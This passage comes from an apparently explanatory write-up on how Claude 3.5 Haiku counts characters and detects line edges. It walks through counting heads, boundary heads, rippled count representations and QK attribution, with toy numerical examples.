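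The ringing is harder to dismiss as a product of PCA, because Gurnee and colleagues also see it in how probes respond to real tokens, and they trained those probes on the residual stream without running PCA first. A probe for one count responds most strongly near that count, less strongly further away, and then somewhat more strongly again. The feature decoders also ring, and they come from a dictionary trained without the correct counts.

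The change in ringing from layer to layer is a better test of the theory. Haiku's count becomes more precise over the first few layers, which means the peak in the similarity pattern narrows. If the number of dimensions stays about the same, the theory predicts stronger ringing. In the 12-point example with five components, reducing the target similarity between neighbours from 0.5 to 0 raises the rebound at the far side from 0.15 to 0.20. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes after each of the first four layers and compared the probes' similarities at counts of 30, 60, 90 and 120. The peaks narrowed and the secondary rings rose with each layer, as the theory predicts.

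### What "optimal" means here

When Gurnee and colleagues call rippled representations optimal, they mean that the truncated pattern is the best approximation to a target they chose, under a measure of error that counts every pair of points equally. They also call the ringing pattern "optimal with respect to a simple physical model", but that model is the simulation, whose forces they also chose. Haiku was trained to predict the next token, without that target or those forces, and some confusions between counts matter far more than others for that prediction. The toy models make it plausible that training would lead to ripples, but they don't prove that Haiku's particular curve gives the lowest prediction error.

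The models also use a circle, although the counts form an interval. On a circle, 150 would be next to 1, but treating a nearly full line of 150 characters like a line that has just begun would not help Haiku.

The ripples don't depend on this shortcut, though. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) proves that sine and cosine waves also arise on an interval if similarity falls off exponentially with distance. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding curve for sequences with two ends, such as historical years. The waves no longer have to complete a whole number of cycles, and the curve stays open. Slow waves still have the largest amplitudes, so a plot of the top two components looks like a simple open loop, and the ripples appear only when more components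 are added.

Whether the counts lie on a circle or an interval affects how accurately they can be read out linearly. Karkada and colleagues show that a linear probe on a circular representation can at best approximate a straight line with a weighted sum of the available waves. With waves of one, two and three cycles, this would explain only about 83 percent of the variance in the count, because the readout has to drop from 150 to 1 between two neighbouring points. The linear regression on Haiku reached 98.5 percent. It used the whole residual stream rather than six dimensions, so the comparison is loose, but a closed circle looks like a poor description of Haiku's counts. An open curve can do better because its ends can be far apart.

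Neither toy model accounts for the fact that the features' ranges widen as the count grows. In both, similarity depends only on the distance between two counts, so 20 and 25 should be as easy to tell apart as 120 and 125. In Haiku, the later pair is harder to tell apart. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their Fourier construction leaves out this widening. The omission may partly explain why the Fourier components fall short of the principal components.

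The simulation also ignores whether a linear map can slide the curve along itself. Haiku needs such a map for an attention head to compare the count with the line width. The Fourier construction has one, but most tightly packed curves do not, so good packing alone would not be enough to give Haiku a usable curve.

Karkada and colleagues also offer a different account of the ripples, in which the pattern of similarities comes from the training text. January appears near February more often than near July, and in general how often two months appear together depends mostly on the time between them. The researchers prove that simple word-embedding models, which learn from such co-occurrences, arrange the months in waves, and they find similar arrangements in large language models. The months formed a circle even after they removed all the statistics on months appearing together, because seasonal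 words such as "ski" and "beach" carry the same information.

The mathematics is nearly the same in both accounts, since each takes a similarity pattern that depends on distance and keeps its largest components. So we can't tell from the ripples alone which account is right for Haiku. Karkada and colleagues cite the linebreaking work as an example of the geometry they want to explain, but they tested their theory on words for times and places. No word in a document stands for "42 characters into the line", so Haiku can't learn the arrangement of its counts from how often words for them appear together. Any effect of the text's statistics would have to be less direct, perhaps arising because positions 42 and 43 tend to call for similar predictions about whether the line will end.

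## How does the model count characters when it sees only tokens?

Haiku must compute the character count from scratch on every line, using only the tokens since the last newline. Gurnee and colleagues call this the most complicated mechanism they studied. Many attention heads in the early layers contribute to the count, and each produces only a rough estimate.

This part of the analysis omits the MLPs because the attention heads' output affects the count representation four times as much. The simplification is reasonable, but if nothing else contributes, the MLPs still account for about a fifth of the effect. The analysis also focuses on the first two layers, since probes can already decode the count fairly well after layer 0.

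### Token lengths in the embedding

The count starts with the token embeddings, which carry information about each token's length in characters. Gurnee and colleagues grouped Haiku's tokens by length, from 1 to 14 characters, and averaged the embeddings in each group. Three principal components capture 70 percent of the variance of these averages. The lengths lie roughly in a circle in the first two components, and the third rises and falls as token length increases. The resulting curve is a smaller version of the rippled curve that Haiku uses for the character count.

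The crosscoder has matching features in layer 0 for short, medium and long words. Their ranges overlap, so a token can activate both the medium and the long feature. Some common tokens activate none of them. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these tokens have their own features, which also carry length information.

A token's length correlates with its other properties. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) points out that short words tend to be frequent function words, such as "the", while longer words are more often rare content words. Longer tokens are also more likely to contain any given letter. The circle in Haiku's embeddings could therefore partly reflect frequency, meaning or spelling.

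Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, give another reason for caution. They tested 16 open models on English words of three to nine letters. A linear classifier that predicted a word's length from the model's internal vectors at that word did no better than one given only the set of letters in the word. This is a demanding comparison because longer words usually contain more different letters, so the set alone is a strong clue to length. The result concerns whole words, which may consist of several tokens, and it doesn't contradict the finding in Haiku. But it suggests that a model may not store length separately from spelling.

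### Adding up with weights that sum to one

To count characters, the model has to add up the lengths of the tokens on the line. Attention is poorly suited to this because a head's weights sum to one, so its output is a weighted average. Three tokens with 5, 3 and 6 characters have an average length of 4.67. If the same three tokens appear twice, the line is twice as long but the average is unchanged.

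*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that a transformer can't count the digits in a string if it has no information about token positions and every token can attend to every other. Attention averages over the tokens, and "10" and "1100" have the same proportion of ones and zeros, so they get the same representation. The proof doesn't cover language models like Haiku, where tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, but these models still need a way to count despite this averaging.

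One solution is to read the count from the attention weights. If a head spreads its attention equally over *c* tokens, each gets a weight of 1/*c*, and an MLP can turn 1/*c* back into *c*. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) shows that the MLP has to grow with the largest count it must handle, which can make it impractically big.

A model can count with a smaller MLP if its attention head can also attend to a token that doesn't need to be counted. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained one-layer transformers to report how often each token appeared in a sequence. Some models received an extra marker at the start of every sequence. The share of attention on this marker varied with the count, so the MLP could read the count from it. One such model, with only two hidden units in its MLP, reached 99.9 percent accuracy on sequences of ten tokens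 drawn from an alphabet of 32. Without the marker, models with softmax attention came close to perfect accuracy only when they had more hidden units than the alphabet had tokens.

An *attention sink* is a token that an attention head attends to by default. The *counting heads* in Haiku, which help turn token lengths into a character count, use the previous newline as their sink. Each line starts after a new newline, so the count restarts automatically.

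### A single counting head, in numbers

Gurnee and colleagues explain the idea with a toy model of one head. At the start of a line, all of the head's attention is on the newline. Each later token takes a fixed share *α* of the attention, so after *j* tokens the newline has 1 − *αj* left. The head writes nothing for the newline. For every other token, it writes a vector in a fixed direction *u*, with a length proportional to the number of characters in the token. If the tokens have lengths *ℓ*₁, *ℓ*₂ and so on, the output is

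*αℓ*₁*u* + *αℓ*₂*u* + … = *αcu*,

where *c* is the character count. The unused attention goes to the newline, where it adds nothing, so the head can produce a sum even though its weights add up to one.

With *α* = 0.1 and tokens of 5, 3 and 6 characters, the head works like this:

| Tokens so far | Length of latest token | Attention on newline | Output along *u* | Character count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
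| 1 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 14 |

For the first ten tokens, the output is a tenth of the character count. After that, no attention remains on the newline to shift to new tokens. An eleventh token can get a share only if the other tokens' shares shrink, and the output becomes an average again. If every token has five characters, the output is 5 after ten tokens and still 5 after twenty, although the line has grown from 50 characters to 100.

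In general, the head works for up to 1/*α* tokens. Tokens in the study's data average about 4.5 characters, so a 150-character line has about 33 tokens, and *α* could be no larger than 0.03. A line with many short tokens would need a smaller *α*.

Keeping each token's share of the attention constant is also hard. If the attention scores are fixed and the newline gets nine times as much weight as any other token, the first token gets 0.1 of the attention, as intended. But three tokens together get 0.25 instead of 0.3, and ten get 0.53 instead of 1. The output would grow more and more slowly along the line unless the scores also changed with distance from the newline.

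Gurnee and colleagues mention a variant in which longer tokens get more attention. At 0.01 per character, the three tokens in the example would get 0.05, 0.03 and 0.06. The head could then write the same vector for every token and still produce an output proportional to the total of 14 characters. Most of the counting heads they examined do give more attention to longer tokens.

Even within its range, the toy head puts every count along a single direction. This makes high counts hard to distinguish (see the previous section), so Haiku needs more than one such head.

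### What the counting heads in Haiku do

The real heads also use the newline as a sink, but their attention starts to shift away from it only after a delay. Each head *h* attends only to the newline for the first *s*ₕ tokens of the line, where *s*ₕ varies by head. It then spreads its attention over recent tokens, up to a maximum of *r*ₕ. The newline gets no attention once the line is about *s*ₕ + *r*ₕ tokens long.

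How a head divides its attention therefore depends on how many tokens the line contains. If all of its attention is on the newline, the line has at most about *s*ₕ tokens. If none of it is, the line has at least about *s*ₕ + *r*ₕ. If only part of it is, the number of tokens is between those two values.

The OV circuit converts this into characters by assuming a typical token length *μ*, which Gurnee and colleagues put at about four. When the head attends to the newline, it strengthens the estimate that the line is about *s*ₕ × *μ* characters long. When it no longer attends to the newline, it strengthens the estimate for (*s*ₕ + *r*ₕ) × *μ* characters. It then corrects for whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than usual.

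The toy head adds up token lengths, while the heads in Haiku mostly estimate the number of tokens and multiply by a typical length. The multiplication needs no separate step because the head's OV matrix maps the embedding of a newline to a vector for low counts and the embedding of an average token to a vector for higher counts.

To see these effects in the weights, Gurnee and colleagues calculated

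*P*ᵀ *W*_OV *E*ₜ,

where *E*ₜ is the average embedding of tokens with *t* characters, *W*_OV is the head's combined OV matrix and *P* contains the probe directions for the character counts. The result shows how much attending to a token of length *t* raises or lowers the evidence for each count. In all four of the layer 0 heads they present, the effect changes direction at a length of about four characters, close to the average of 4.5 and the median of 4.

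The calculation is based on the heads' weights, so it doesn't depend on a particular prompt. But it also uses average embeddings, and the groups of tokens being averaged may differ in frequency and meaning as well as length. If a head partly relies on frequency, it should overestimate the length of short, rare tokens.

### Head L0H1

Gurnee and colleagues work through one head in detail. They call it L0H1, after its layer and its number within that layer. It attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. The counts that it supports depend on what it attends to:

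| What L0H1 attends to | Counts it raises | Counts it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| The newline | 5 to 20 | 30 to 80 |
| Other tokens, before any correction | About 40 | |
| Correction for short tokens (under 4 characters) | 10 to 35 | Above 40 |
| Correction for long tokens (5 or more) | Above 40 | 10 to 35 |

When L0H1 attends only to the newline, the line has at most three other tokens. Three tokens usually total about 15 characters and rarely more than 30, so it makes sense for the head to support counts from 5 to 20 and suppress higher ones.

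When the head no longer attends to the newline, the line has about eight tokens or more. At about five characters each, including spaces, eight tokens make 40 characters, which is the head's default estimate. The correction then lowers the estimate if the tokens are short and raises it if they are long. If the head still partly attends to the newline, its output is a mixture of the two patterns, weighted by the attention each receives.

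We can try this on the last line of the aluminum prompt, "element with atomic number 13, also called". If every word, the number and the comma are single tokens, the line has eight tokens averaging 5.25 characters. By "called", L0H1 should have moved most of its attention off the newline, so its default estimate is about 40. The tokens are a little longer than usual, which should push the estimate slightly higher. The true count is 42.

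The agreement is good partly by luck, because the line has about the number of tokens the default assumes. L0H1 would start from the same default on a 20-token line, which would typically have 90 characters. It can adjust for the lengths of the tokens it attends to, but its attention no longer shows how many tokens came before those.

The typical token length is approximate. Gurnee and colleagues use about four characters in their general formula and about five in their explanation of L0H1, and they report a measured average of 4.5. For eight tokens, these values give estimates of 32, 40 and 36 characters. The model doesn't store any of these numbers as a constant, so the formula is best read as a summary of what the weights do.

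### Why one head is not enough

The other counting heads work like L0H1, but their attention moves off the newline at different points in the line. Each head is useful mainly over the stretch where its attention is moving, so together they cover the line. Four heads in layer 0 follow this pattern. A fifth important head, which Gurnee and colleagues leave out of their plots of individual heads, attends to the previous token.

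Several heads are also necessary to make the curve. A head's output is a weighted mixture of its inputs after a linear transformation, so it can't bend anything that was straight before. In layer 0 the inputs are embeddings, and a word's embedding is the same at the start of a line as at the end. Suppose that a head writes the vector **n** for a newline and **t** for a typical token, and that a share *a* of its attention is on the newline. Its output is

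*a***n** + (1 − *a*)**t** = **t** + *a*(**n** − **t**).

As the line grows, *a* falls from one to zero. Whether it falls steadily or in jumps, the output stays on the straight segment between **n** and **t**. Gurnee and colleagues plotted the average output of each layer 0 head and found that it moves along an almost straight line.

The summed output of several heads can follow a bent path if their attention shifts away from the newline at different token positions. Suppose two heads write in perpendicular directions. Head A's output goes from 0 to 1 between the fourth and eighth tokens, and head B's does the same between the sixth and tenth.

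| Tokens since newline | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Head B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

If we plot A horizontally and B vertically, the sum moves right, then diagonally, then up. Each head's output moves in only one direction, but their sum traces a curve with two bends. More heads with different offsets would add bends in other directions. Five such heads can produce a curve in at most five dimensions, close to the six that capture most of the variation in Haiku's average vectors at layer 2.

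The argument assumes that the MLPs contribute little. An MLP is nonlinear, so it could bend the output of a single head. Gurnee and colleagues state this condition, and their factor of four suggests that attention produces most of the curvature, though the MLPs may add some.

### A second pass in layer 1

Heads in layer 1 repeat the operation with better inputs. They still respond to the lengths of the tokens they attend to, but each token's residual stream now also contains a first estimate of its own character count. These estimates already lie along a curve, so a single layer 1 head can output a curve too. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed from the weights that the layer 1 heads use these estimates, by passing the layer 0 count directions through each head's OV matrix and comparing the results with the count directions in layer 1.

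The second pass appears to make the count more precise. It could do this by combining the estimates from several tokens on the same line, so that some of their errors cancel out. The benefit would be limited, because neighbouring tokens base their estimates on mostly the same text and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the heads' estimates by comparing the heads' summed output with the 150 probe directions and taking the best match as the predicted count. The five important heads in layer 0 reached an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reached 0.97. If every count from 1 to 150 were equally common, these figures would correspond to typical errors of about 11 and 7.5 characters.

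The linear regression on the whole residual stream did better, with an R² of 0.985. Some of the difference may come from the MLPs and the remaining heads, and some may come from the method, since a regression is fitted to minimise error while the best-matching probe can only give one of 150 fixed counts.

The R² values show that the output of these heads contains a fairly accurate count, but not how much worse Haiku would be at breaking lines without a particular head.

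Other models may count characters in later layers. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports that in seven open models, linear probes read the count most accurately somewhere after the first two layers.

### Where the count should go wrong

A method based on the number of tokens should make its largest errors on text with unusual token lengths. At 4.5 characters per token, 20 tokens make 90 characters, but at 3.5 they make only 70. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) found in *How Long Is a Piece of String?* that tokenisation varies a lot between models and kinds of text, and that common rules of thumb about token length are too simple. Training can fit Haiku's heads to its own vocabulary, but no fixed value of *μ* will suit every document.

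The correction for token length should remove much of this error. But the diagram of L0H1 shows a fairly crude adjustment, which moves the estimate one way for long tokens and the other way for short ones, rather than adding up exact lengths as the toy head does. Tokens with no width, such as the markers for capital letters, add to the line's token count but not to its character count, so the estimate could be too high for a line full of capitalised names unless the correction makes up for it.

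Errors should also build up along the line. If token lengths vary independently around their average with a standard deviation of 2.5 characters, an estimate based only on the number of tokens would typically be off by 7.5 characters after nine tokens and by 14 after 33. This could help explain why the ranges of Haiku's count features widen as the count grows. Gurnee and colleagues suggest a related reason, that the start of the line gives the features a natural anchor, which is compatible with this explanation because few tokens have added error that early in the line.

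A direct test would compare lines that have the same number of characters but different numbers of tokens. If the correction is incomplete, Haiku should overestimate the character count on lines of many short tokens and underestimate it on lines of a few long ones.

The method can also fail because it works only if the heads attend to the right token. Certain inserted characters, such as @@, can draw some of these heads away from the newline and disrupt the count.

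## How does the model sense that the edge of the line is near?

A line of 42 characters is nearly full if the line width is 50 but only about half full if it is 80. Haiku therefore has to compare the character count with the width, which it can only estimate from earlier lines. Some attention heads record the length of each finished line on the newline token that ends it. At each word of the current line, other heads attend to those newlines and respond if the count is getting close to the line width.

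### The length of a finished line

Gurnee and colleagues found a family of features that are active on newline tokens and respond to the number of characters since the previous newline. Like the character-count features, they cover overlapping ranges. The researchers hadn't expected the width to be represented only on newlines, which was one reason their early attempt with probes failed. Some of those probes also targeted a combination of the token's position and the line width that Haiku doesn't represent cleanly.

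A finished line's length never changes, so the model can compute it once, store it there, and use attention to retrieve it at later words.

Haiku seems to measure finished lines much as it counts characters in the current one, but with a partly different set of heads. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the heads differ because of the attention sink. At an ordinary word, a counting head attends by default to the most recent newline. At a newline, the most recent newline is the token itself, so a head attending there would measure an empty line. To measure the finished line, a head has to attend to the previous newline instead.

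*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examines one of these line-width heads with a tool that shows what a head attends to across a broad sample of text. The head is in an early layer and attends from each newline to a previous one. It computes the length of the line with help from counting heads in the layer before.

The line-width head also does two unrelated jobs. Haiku's tokeniser splits years from 1000 to 1999 in two, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It often does the same with long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". When Luger and colleagues applied PCA to the head's queries, keys and outputs, the three behaviours formed separate clusters each time. The name "line-width head" therefore describes only what the head does in linebreaking. If a researcher deleted the whole head to test its role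 in that task, the model might also get worse at handling years and long words.

### From several lines to one width

A finished line is usually a little shorter than the line width, because words rarely fill the width exactly. In the aluminum prompt, the finished lines have 49 and 47 characters, and the width could be anything from 49 to 52.

Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how Haiku combines several lines into one estimate. They mention that it could use the longest line so far or a moving average that gives recent lines more weight. The table applies some simple rules to the aluminum prompt, where the last line has 42 characters so far.

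| Rule | Estimated width | Characters remaining | Does " aluminum" (9) fit? | Does " tin" (4) fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last line only | 47 | 5 | No | Yes |
| Plain average | 48 | 6 | No | Yes |
| Longest line so far | 49 | 7 | No | Yes |
| Largest width the breaks allow | 52 | 10 | Yes | Yes |

The first three rules lead to the same decision, so we can't tell from Haiku's prediction on this prompt which of them it uses, if any. The last rule gives a different answer for "aluminum", even though it is consistent with the text. We would expect a model that relies on the lengths of earlier lines and largely ignores the upper bounds to favor a newline, as Haiku does, but a model that weighed all four widths could favor it too.

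On a longer text, the Gettysburg Address wrapped at 40 characters, the longest-line rule gives the correct width after two lines, while the plain average is still 2.5 characters short after four. A steady shortfall like this need not cause errors, since training could adjust later parts of the network to allow for it. If the line width changed from 80 characters to 60, the longest-line rule would never adjust, whereas a moving average would do so after a few lines. Text that narrows partway through could therefore help distinguish these two rules, but Gurnee and colleagues list changing widths among the things they did not study.

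Haiku seems to use more than the most recent line. Gurnee and colleagues found another family of features that respond to how far short of the limit a line ended. These features help predict the next word, because if a line ends *c* characters short, the next word must have at least *c* letters or it would have fitted. In the Gettysburg example, the first line ends six characters short and the next word is "fathers", which has seven letters. The fourth line ends three short and the next word is "men", which has three. A line's length alone isn't enough to tell whether it ended early, so these features must depend on a width estimate from earlier lines.

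### How the researchers found the comparison

The attribution graph for the aluminum prompt had several arrows from the previous newline to features that predict a newline. Something at the previous newline clearly contributed to the prediction, but the graph couldn't show why an attention head attended to that token.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, introduced a method that fills this gap, called QK attribution. An attention score depends on two vectors, one for the current token (the query side) and one for the token it might attend to (the key side). Suppose that a sparse dictionary rebuilds the first as Σₐ *f*ₐ*d*ₐ and the second as Σ_b *g*_b*e*_b, where *f* and *g* are the features' activities and *d* and *e* are their directions. The score is then

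*s* = Σₐ Σ_b *f*ₐ *g*_b (*d*ₐᵀ *W*_QK *e*_b),

where *W*_QK = *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K, plus terms for biases and for whatever the dictionary fails to capture. Each term in the sum belongs to one pair of features, so the researcher can list the pairs in order of size and see which contributed most to the score.

For the aluminum prompt, the most important key feature was "the previous line was 40–60 characters long", and the most important query feature was "the current character count is 35–50". So the head apparently attended more strongly to the newline when the current count was somewhat below the length of the earlier line. Several count features were often active at once, at different strengths, which led the researchers to suspect that they were pieces of a continuous curve.

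Kamath and colleagues note that QK attribution explains attention scores but not attention itself, because the softmax makes each token's attention depend on the other tokens' scores. A newline with a high score gets little attention if another token scores higher. The list of feature pairs was therefore a good clue to what the head compares, but researchers still had to measure where it attends.

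### Why a straight line would not do

Suppose that the model stored the character count *i* as the length of a vector in one direction, and the line width *k* as the length of a vector in another. A QK circuit multiplies the two vectors together through a matrix, so its score would be a constant times *i* × *k*. This is no use for finding the edge:

| Character count | Line width | Characters remaining | Product |
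|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 2,250 |
| 45 | 100 | 55 | 4,500 |
| 95 | 100 | 5 | 9,500 |

The first and third lines are equally close to the edge, but their products differ by a factor of more than four. The second line is only half full, yet its product is twice that of the first. No threshold on the product could separate nearly full lines from the rest at every width.

Gurnee and colleagues give this argument for why the model needs extra dimensions to compare the two quantities. It holds if each quantity has only a single direction, but a network can get around it by adding a constant alongside each number, which is easy to do. If the current word supplies the vector (*i*, 1) and the newline supplies (1, −*k*), their dot product is *i* − *k*, which is minus the number of characters remaining. If some other token always had a score of −8, the head would switch to the newline when fewer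 than eight characters remained, whatever the line width.

So a nearly straight code could detect the edge in principle, but it would do so poorly because normalisation leaves high counts pointing in almost the same direction. The need for precision seems to explain the curve better than the idea that numbers on a straight line can't be compared.

### Turning one curve to match another

If both quantities lie on a circle, a rotation is enough to compare them. Place count *i* at the angle *ωi* and width *k* at the angle *ωk*, where *ω* is the angle between neighbouring numbers. If a head rotates the count by a further *ωε*, the dot product of the two vectors becomes

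cos *ω*(*i* + *ε* − *k*) = cos *ω*(*ε* − *r*),

where *r* = *k* − *i* is the number of characters remaining. The count and the width no longer appear separately, so the score depends only on the distance to the edge. It is highest when exactly *ε* characters remain. With *ε* = 5, for example, a count of 45 matches a width of 50, and a count of 95 matches a width of 100.

The head needs this offset because the model has to decide whether to break the line before writing the next word. Without a rotation, the match would be strongest when the count equals the width, and the line is already full at that point.

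A single circle gives an imprecise signal. With 150 numbers spaced 2.4 degrees apart, a distance that is wrong by five characters still gets 98 percent of the maximum score. Adding circles that the numbers go round more than once makes the signal more precise. The table compares one circle with an equal mixture of three, which the numbers go round once, twice and three times.

| Characters from the best match | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
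|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wave | 1 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Three waves | 1 | 0.90 | 0.63 | −0.08 |

The ripples in Haiku's curves make the comparison more precise, but they also make the score rise slightly again at distances far from the match. Gurnee and colleagues see these false echoes in the boundary heads' scores and say that the softmax keeps them from doing harm. The softmax is exponential, so it greatly exaggerates differences. If the head multiplies similarities by 10, an echo with a similarity of 0.15 gets about one five-thousandth of the weight of a perfect match.

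### One map for every width

To compare counts at every width, the head needs a single linear map that moves each count *ε* places along the curve. If the curve is made of waves, each wave has its own pair of coordinates, and the map rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the wave's speed. In the example with three waves, the map moves a count five places by rotating the pairs by 12, 24 and 36 degrees. The same three angles work whether the count is 20 or 120.

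Most curves have no such map. A linear map in six dimensions is completely determined by where it sends six independent vectors. If it moves six of the counts correctly, that fixes where it sends the other 144, and on an irregular curve those results will generally be wrong.

Gurnee and colleagues prove that a map can move every point one place along in their Fourier construction, where similarity depends only on how far apart two points are on a circle. The move leaves all the similarities unchanged. It therefore preserves the independent components of the similarity pattern, so it still works when we keep only the largest few.

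Storan and colleagues show that this is part of a more general pattern. They prove that if the statistics of a family of words stay the same under some group of transformations, the learned word vectors are made up of entries from the group's basic matrix representations, so each transformation acts on the vectors as a linear map. Circles and waves are the special case in which the transformations are steps around a cycle. The theorem is about word embeddings and doesn't directly apply to character counts, but it explains why a regular structure in the data can give a network geometry that is easy to compute with.

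Haiku's curve only approximates this ideal. Its ranges widen as the count grows, so one character is a smaller step along the curve at 140 than at 40. A map that moves 40 to exactly 45 might therefore move 140 too far or not far enough. For each boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues find the best match in every row of the comparison and report the average offset. This average could hide a gradual drift, with the head responding slightly earlier or later on wide lines than on narrow ones.

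### What the boundary heads do

To see whether a real head works this way, Gurnee and colleagues used the attribution graph to find an attention head, which they call a *boundary head*, that activates features for an approaching edge. They trained 150 probes for the line width to match the 150 for the character count. They then passed the count directions through the head's *W*_Q matrix and the width directions through its *W*_K matrix, so that they could compare the two sets as the head does. They did the same for a random head in the same layer.

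| Where the two sets are compared | Highest cosine similarity | Where the best match falls |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | About 0.25 | Count equal to width |
| Boundary head | Close to 1 | Count slightly below width |
| Random head | Almost no structure | No clear match |

In the residual stream, the two curves point in mostly different directions, although they are already in the right order. The boundary head brings them together and slides one along the other. In a three-dimensional plot, this looks like a twist, and Gurnee and colleagues call it that.

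The head compares vectors in a much smaller space than the residual stream, where vectors line up more easily, so a similarity close to 1 is less striking than it would be in the residual stream. It is more telling that the best match lies slightly to one side at count after count, because a head would need this offset to signal the edge in advance. The comparison with a random head shows that a small space doesn't produce this pattern by itself, though it covers only one head.

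These comparisons come from the model's weights and don't depend on any particular prompt. Gurnee and colleagues also measured how strongly the boundary heads attend to the newline as the line fills up. The attention peaks at a certain distance from the edge, as expected from the weights. This measurement matters because tokens compete for attention, and cosine similarities leave that competition out.

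The head's two circuits can also work independently. The QK circuit determines whether the edge is near, while the OV circuit copies information from the separator that the head attended to. Gurnee and colleagues say the same method therefore works with other separators, such as double newlines or the vertical bars in a table.

Combining several lines may even help Haiku. A document usually contains many earlier newlines, each with its own line length, and a head can divide its attention among them. At the end of the aluminum prompt, the count is 42, which is five less than the length of one finished line and seven less than the length of the other. A head with an offset of about six would match both newlines well, so its output could combine evidence from both. Whether this happens depends on how strongly the head's attention is weighted toward the latest newline.

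### Why one boundary head is not enough

Haiku has several boundary heads, each with a different offset. Gurnee and colleagues studied three in the same layer, numbering them 0 to 2. They found similar sets in other layers, usually with about three heads each.

To see what the heads contribute, the researchers trained more probes to predict the number of characters remaining, up to 39. Their test data uses many line widths, so the same distance from the edge occurs at many different character counts. This let them separate the two quantities, which an experiment with a single width can't do. T-Tech, for example, wrapped all the text in its study of open models at 150 characters, so the number of characters remaining was almost always 150 minus the count, and a probe that could predict one could also predict the other.

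If Haiku had only head 0, it could not distinguish 5 characters remaining from 17, because the head's output is similar in both cases. The output peaks at one distance and falls off on both sides, so each level below the peak occurs at two distances. The output also changes little near the peak, so neighbouring distances are hard to distinguish there.

The three heads make up for each other's weaknesses, since their outputs change most over different ranges:

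| Characters remaining | 0–5 | 5–10 | 10–15 | 15–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | Changes most | Changes most | | Changes most |
| Head 1 | | | Changes most | Changes most |
| Head 2 | | Changes most | Changes most | |

Heads 1 and 2 together can resolve the confusion between 5 and 17 characters. Head 1's output changes a lot between 10 and 20 characters, and head 2's between 5 and 15, so their combined output should be different at 5 than at 17.

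For example, suppose two heads write in perpendicular directions and, with *r* characters remaining, head A writes cos(9°*r*) and head B writes sin(9°*r*).

| Characters remaining | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |
| Head B | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |

Head B can't distinguish 5 characters from 15, but head A can. Head B is also nearly useless around its peak, where going from 10 characters to 11 changes its output by only 0.01. If we plot the two outputs together, the points lie on a semicircle. Each extra character moves the point by the same distance, 0.16, so the two heads together are equally precise everywhere, although neither is on its own.

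The real heads are less tidy, but the result is similar. Two principal components capture 92 percent of the variance in the representation of characters remaining. Within this plane, each head's output moves along an almost straight line, and the sum of all three follows a curve with evenly spaced points. A single head couldn't produce this curve, for the same reason that a single counting head in layer 0 couldn't produce one. After finding the first boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that others must supply the curvature, and then found them. This successful prediction is better evidence for the geometric account than a description fitted afterwards would be.

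Luger and colleagues point out that each linebreaking head makes sense by itself, even though together the heads produce complex behaviour. They contrast this with a harder case, which they suspect exists but have not yet confirmed in a real language model, where a behaviour is spread over several heads and a researcher can't recognise it by looking at any one of them.

In the appendix, Gurnee and colleagues show three boundary heads with a wider variety of twists. One matches counts with equal widths, one with larger widths, and one with smaller widths. The third could help the model judge the distance to the edge when earlier lines were short. The newline stores the length of a finished line, which may have ended several characters before the limit, so the count on a later line can exceed the stored length. On the third line of the Gettysburg example, the count reaches 39, five more than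 the length of the first line.

### Does Haiku use the characters remaining?

About a third of the way through the model, the boundary heads activate a family of features that respond to how close the edge of the line is. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to boundary cells. At this stage, the features do not depend on the next word, so they are active near the end of a line whether that word is "tin" or "aluminum".

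Gurnee and colleagues tested this representation with the same two experiments they used for the character count. In the ablation, they deleted the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining, and the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. In the substitution, at the last token of the aluminum prompt, they replaced the average vector for the true number of characters remaining with the average vector for another number. The probability of a newline changed with the number they inserted.

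"Aluminum" needs nine characters, or ten with a full stop. The model should confidently break the line if it estimates that only two or three characters are left, and write the word if it estimates ten or more.

This substitution is in some ways cleaner than the earlier swap of character counts. The averages for character counts could contain some information about the line width, but an average for eight characters remaining combines lines of every width, so it is much less specific to any of them. This substitution also required changing only the last token, whereas the earlier one involved two.

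But tokens with two or three characters remaining nearly always come just before a line break, so their average vector could contain signs of a coming newline other than the distance to the edge. Inserting it might then raise the probability of a newline directly. Repeating the experiment on the prompt with element 50 would help to rule this out. If Haiku compares the distance with the length of the next word, the switch should come at about four characters for "tin", instead of nine or ten for "aluminum".

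## How does the model decide whether the next word fits?

To decide whether to break the line, Haiku has to compare the number of characters left with the length of the word it is about to write. At the end of the aluminum prompt, eight characters are left, which is enough for " tin" but not for " aluminum". Haiku makes this comparison late in the network.

### Features that predict a break

In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, two paths lead to the newline. One carries the distance to the edge, which the boundary heads supply about a third of the way through the model. The other identifies element 13 as aluminum and ends in a feature that Gurnee and colleagues label "say aluminum". The two paths are the largest inputs to a late feature called a *break predictor*. This feature raises the probability of a newline and lowers the probability of "aluminum", even though the "say aluminum"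 feature helps activate it.

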